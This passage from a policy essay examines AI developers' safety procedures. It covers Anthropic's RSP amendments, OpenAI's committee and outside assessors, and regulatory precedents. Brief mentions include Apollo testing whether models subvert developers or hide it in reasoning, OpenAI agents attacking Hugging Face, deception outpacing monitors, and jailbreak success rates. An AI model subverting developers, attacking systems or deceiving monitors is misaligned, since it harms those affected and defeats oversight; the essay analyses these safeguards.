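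The four outside assessors are meant to complement the safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to test four claims, including that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers and that a model's written reasoning would reveal any such attempt. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. While the pilot lasts, this is more independent scrutiny than most company procedures provide.

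### Whether the procedures stay the same

Anthropic's record since the rewrite of February 2026 doesn't fit the claim that procedures last while thresholds change. All four amendments in that period changed a procedure, and three also changed a threshold.

| Version | Change to procedures | Threshold reworded |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2026 | How Anthropic uses staff feedback on Risk Reports | AI research |
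| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews, approves reviewers and receives regular briefings | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | When Anthropic analyses single models between Risk Reports | Novel weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Who reads unredacted reports, how recent the information must be, and how reviewers share the work | AI research |

Some of these changes added scrutiny, especially the Trust's new role in version 3.2. Version 3.4 reduced scrutiny somewhat by cutting the number of people guaranteed access to fully unredacted reports to 200, though all staff with regular clearance still receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic relies on these readers to object if the public version hides too much, so their number is a safeguard.

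The new number will also become outdated as Anthropic grows. The old rule covered everyone with regular clearance, so its coverage grew with the company, but 200 is fixed. The new rule guarantees access for 10% of employees with regular clearance if there are 2,000 of them, but only 2% if there are 10,000. Anthropic had a good reason to limit access, but a percentage would have achieved that just as well.

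Version 3.4 also clarified that different outside reviewers can each read a different part of a Risk Report, as long as together they cover all of it. This makes it easier to find experts, but it also means that no single outside reviewer has to see the whole argument. If one reviewer examines how well a model can deceive people and another examines the monitoring meant to catch that deception, both may miss that the monitoring was designed for a less deceptive model.

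The procedures that have survived since 2023 are simple ones, such as having a Responsible Scaling Officer and requiring board approval for changes. Reporting intervals, reader lists and cut-off dates go out of date much as tests do. A drafter would do better to entrench an independent body's existence, its right to information and its freedom to publish, and leave the schedule to the annex.

OpenAI's experience also supports entrenching procedures rather than detailed rules. In August 2026 it was rewriting its whole safety rulebook, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November the Foundation's committee was still overseeing safety decisions. OpenAI could rewrite the rulebook on its own authority, but it had promised two attorneys general that the committee would oversee safety. It made that promise only a little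 over a year ago, so this is weak evidence of permanence.

### Whether procedures constrain anyone

A lasting procedure can still achieve nothing. Karnofsky concedes that the RSP can't force Anthropic's Risk Reports to be good. No wording could guarantee that, since a company can answer every required question badly. GovAI adds that for now Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

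Karnofsky replies that outsiders can read the results and compare them, so a company that publishes a thin report will look bad next to a competitor that publishes a thorough one. This would work better if more companies took part, but GovAI wrote in early 2026 that no frontier developer other than Anthropic gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. Readers can compare Anthropic's reports with each other, but most readers will never see the confidential data that METR needed to find a serious weakness in one of them.

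GovAI also identifies a limit that better reports wouldn't remove. Breaking Anthropic's old pledge to pause would have caused a public scandal and perhaps brought in regulators. A Risk Report that admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead won't cause the same reaction, because Anthropic will have done what it promised. GovAI suggests some inexpensive additions, such as minimum staffing or funding for the Roadmap's goals and a requirement that the board approve the release of the most capable models.

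#### Procedures that existed and didn't help

OpenAI had a safety committee, an advisory group and internal reporting channels before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report. The employees said no new security measures followed. A spokesman replied that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously and has channels for reporting them.

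The committee could have stopped the tests only if somebody had told it about them, and the report doesn't establish whether anyone did. A body with the right to halt a model needs reliable information that doesn't pass through the executives who want to release the model. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring an anonymous reporting channel and regular summaries for directors of what is reported.

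Safety cases can also fail, even in industries with long experience of them. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for the Nimrod, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the document as paperwork. They missed the danger that probably caused the fire. A dissenting report like OpenAI's is a sensible remedy, provided its author has the time and standing to press the objections.

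### What happened when governments required planning

Governments have used such procedural duties for decades, so there is some evidence of how well they work. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three ways to regulate a company. A regulator can prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter. It can require a result, such as keeping pollution below a set level. Or it can require the company to study its own risks and plan how to reduce them, which the paper calls management-based regulation. Some food safety rules, for example, make processors identify where contamination could enter production and monitor those points.

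Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning duties suit industries where companies differ too much for one technology to fit them all and where regulators can't easily measure the results. Frontier AI matches this description well, because its worst risks haven't occurred and the tests for them are unreliable. But Coglianese and Lazer stress that somebody must be able to tell a good plan from a bad one, and that this oversight matters more as the company's interests diverge from the public's.

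Lori Bennear measured the effect of planning duties in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Fourteen American states had passed laws that made factories review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it, but generally didn't make them carry out the plans. Bennear followed just over 31,000 factories and compared how their toxic releases changed in states with and without such laws. The laws cut releases to roughly 30% below what they would otherwise have been, and factories under them were more likely to take steps to avoid producing the pollution. The effect seems to have faded after about six years.

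A 30% reduction is impressive for a law that only requires planning. Wasted chemicals cost money, so many plants probably found savings once they had to look for them for the first time. The effect may have faded because the cheap improvements ran out. An AI developer's Risk Report could similarly reveal neglected measures that cost little, but it is much less likely to make a company delay its main product.

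The plants also reported these figures themselves. A plant had to report a chemical only if it used more than a certain amount, so one that dropped just below that amount appeared to have stopped releasing the chemical. In a later article, Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. Nobody has a comparable measure of catastrophic AI risk, so it would be hard to notice if the benefit of Risk Reports faded after six years.

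### Promising not to fall below present protection

A developer can promise to keep at least the level of protection it has now, which commits it to more than a procedure but doesn't require it to predict which safeguards it will need. Anthropic does this for its existing ASL-3 safeguards, writing that "specifics may change" but that it will "maintain equally or more robust measures over time".

This kind of clause fixes the strength of the safeguards but not the remaining risk. Suppose a filter lets through 4% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. If the next model gives far more useful answers, the same 4% is more dangerous, even though the filter is just as robust. In its policy, Anthropic promises to maintain the measures but, because attackers keep adapting, only expects to keep the remaining risk low.

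Someone also has to decide whether a new safeguard is as strong as the old one. When Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025, it reported that 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against an unprotected model and 4.4% against a protected one. Those attempts reflected what attackers knew at the time. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of the attacks known in 2025 but only 70% of those known in 2027, and its replacement blocks 92% of the old attacks and 90% of the new ones. The replacement is better for users in 2027, but a strict reader could call it a weakening because it blocks fewer of the 2025 attacks.

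It is harder to judge whether protection has weakened when a company changes several safeguards at once. If Anthropic strengthens its filters but exempts additional trusted customers from them, the overall effect depends on who those customers are. Anthropic's decision in 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders from its security standard was also hard to judge. Karnofsky recalls that some people had understood ASL-3 to cover skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, while others had never thought so. People who disagreed about what the standard already covered could hardly have agreed on whether a later version was weaker.

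A similar argument arose in American air pollution law. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency replaced its limit on ozone averaged over one hour with a limit averaged over eight. Its transition rules let some regions drop requirements connected with the old limit. The Clean Air Act has a provision against weakening controls in this way, and in 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that several of the requirements had to stay, including fees for large polluters in the worst regions if those regions missed their deadline. Although the new limit was stricter overall, the change in measurement had loosened part of the law.

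Anthropic currently decides for itself whether its measures are equally robust, and publishes updates in its Risk Reports. It could make the promise easier to check by keeping a working copy of the original filters and a written list of the attackers they were meant to stop. An outside reviewer could then test the old and new filters against current attacks. The reviewer would still have to decide which attacks matter most, but Anthropic would no longer be the only one judging whether the new filters are as robust as the old ones.
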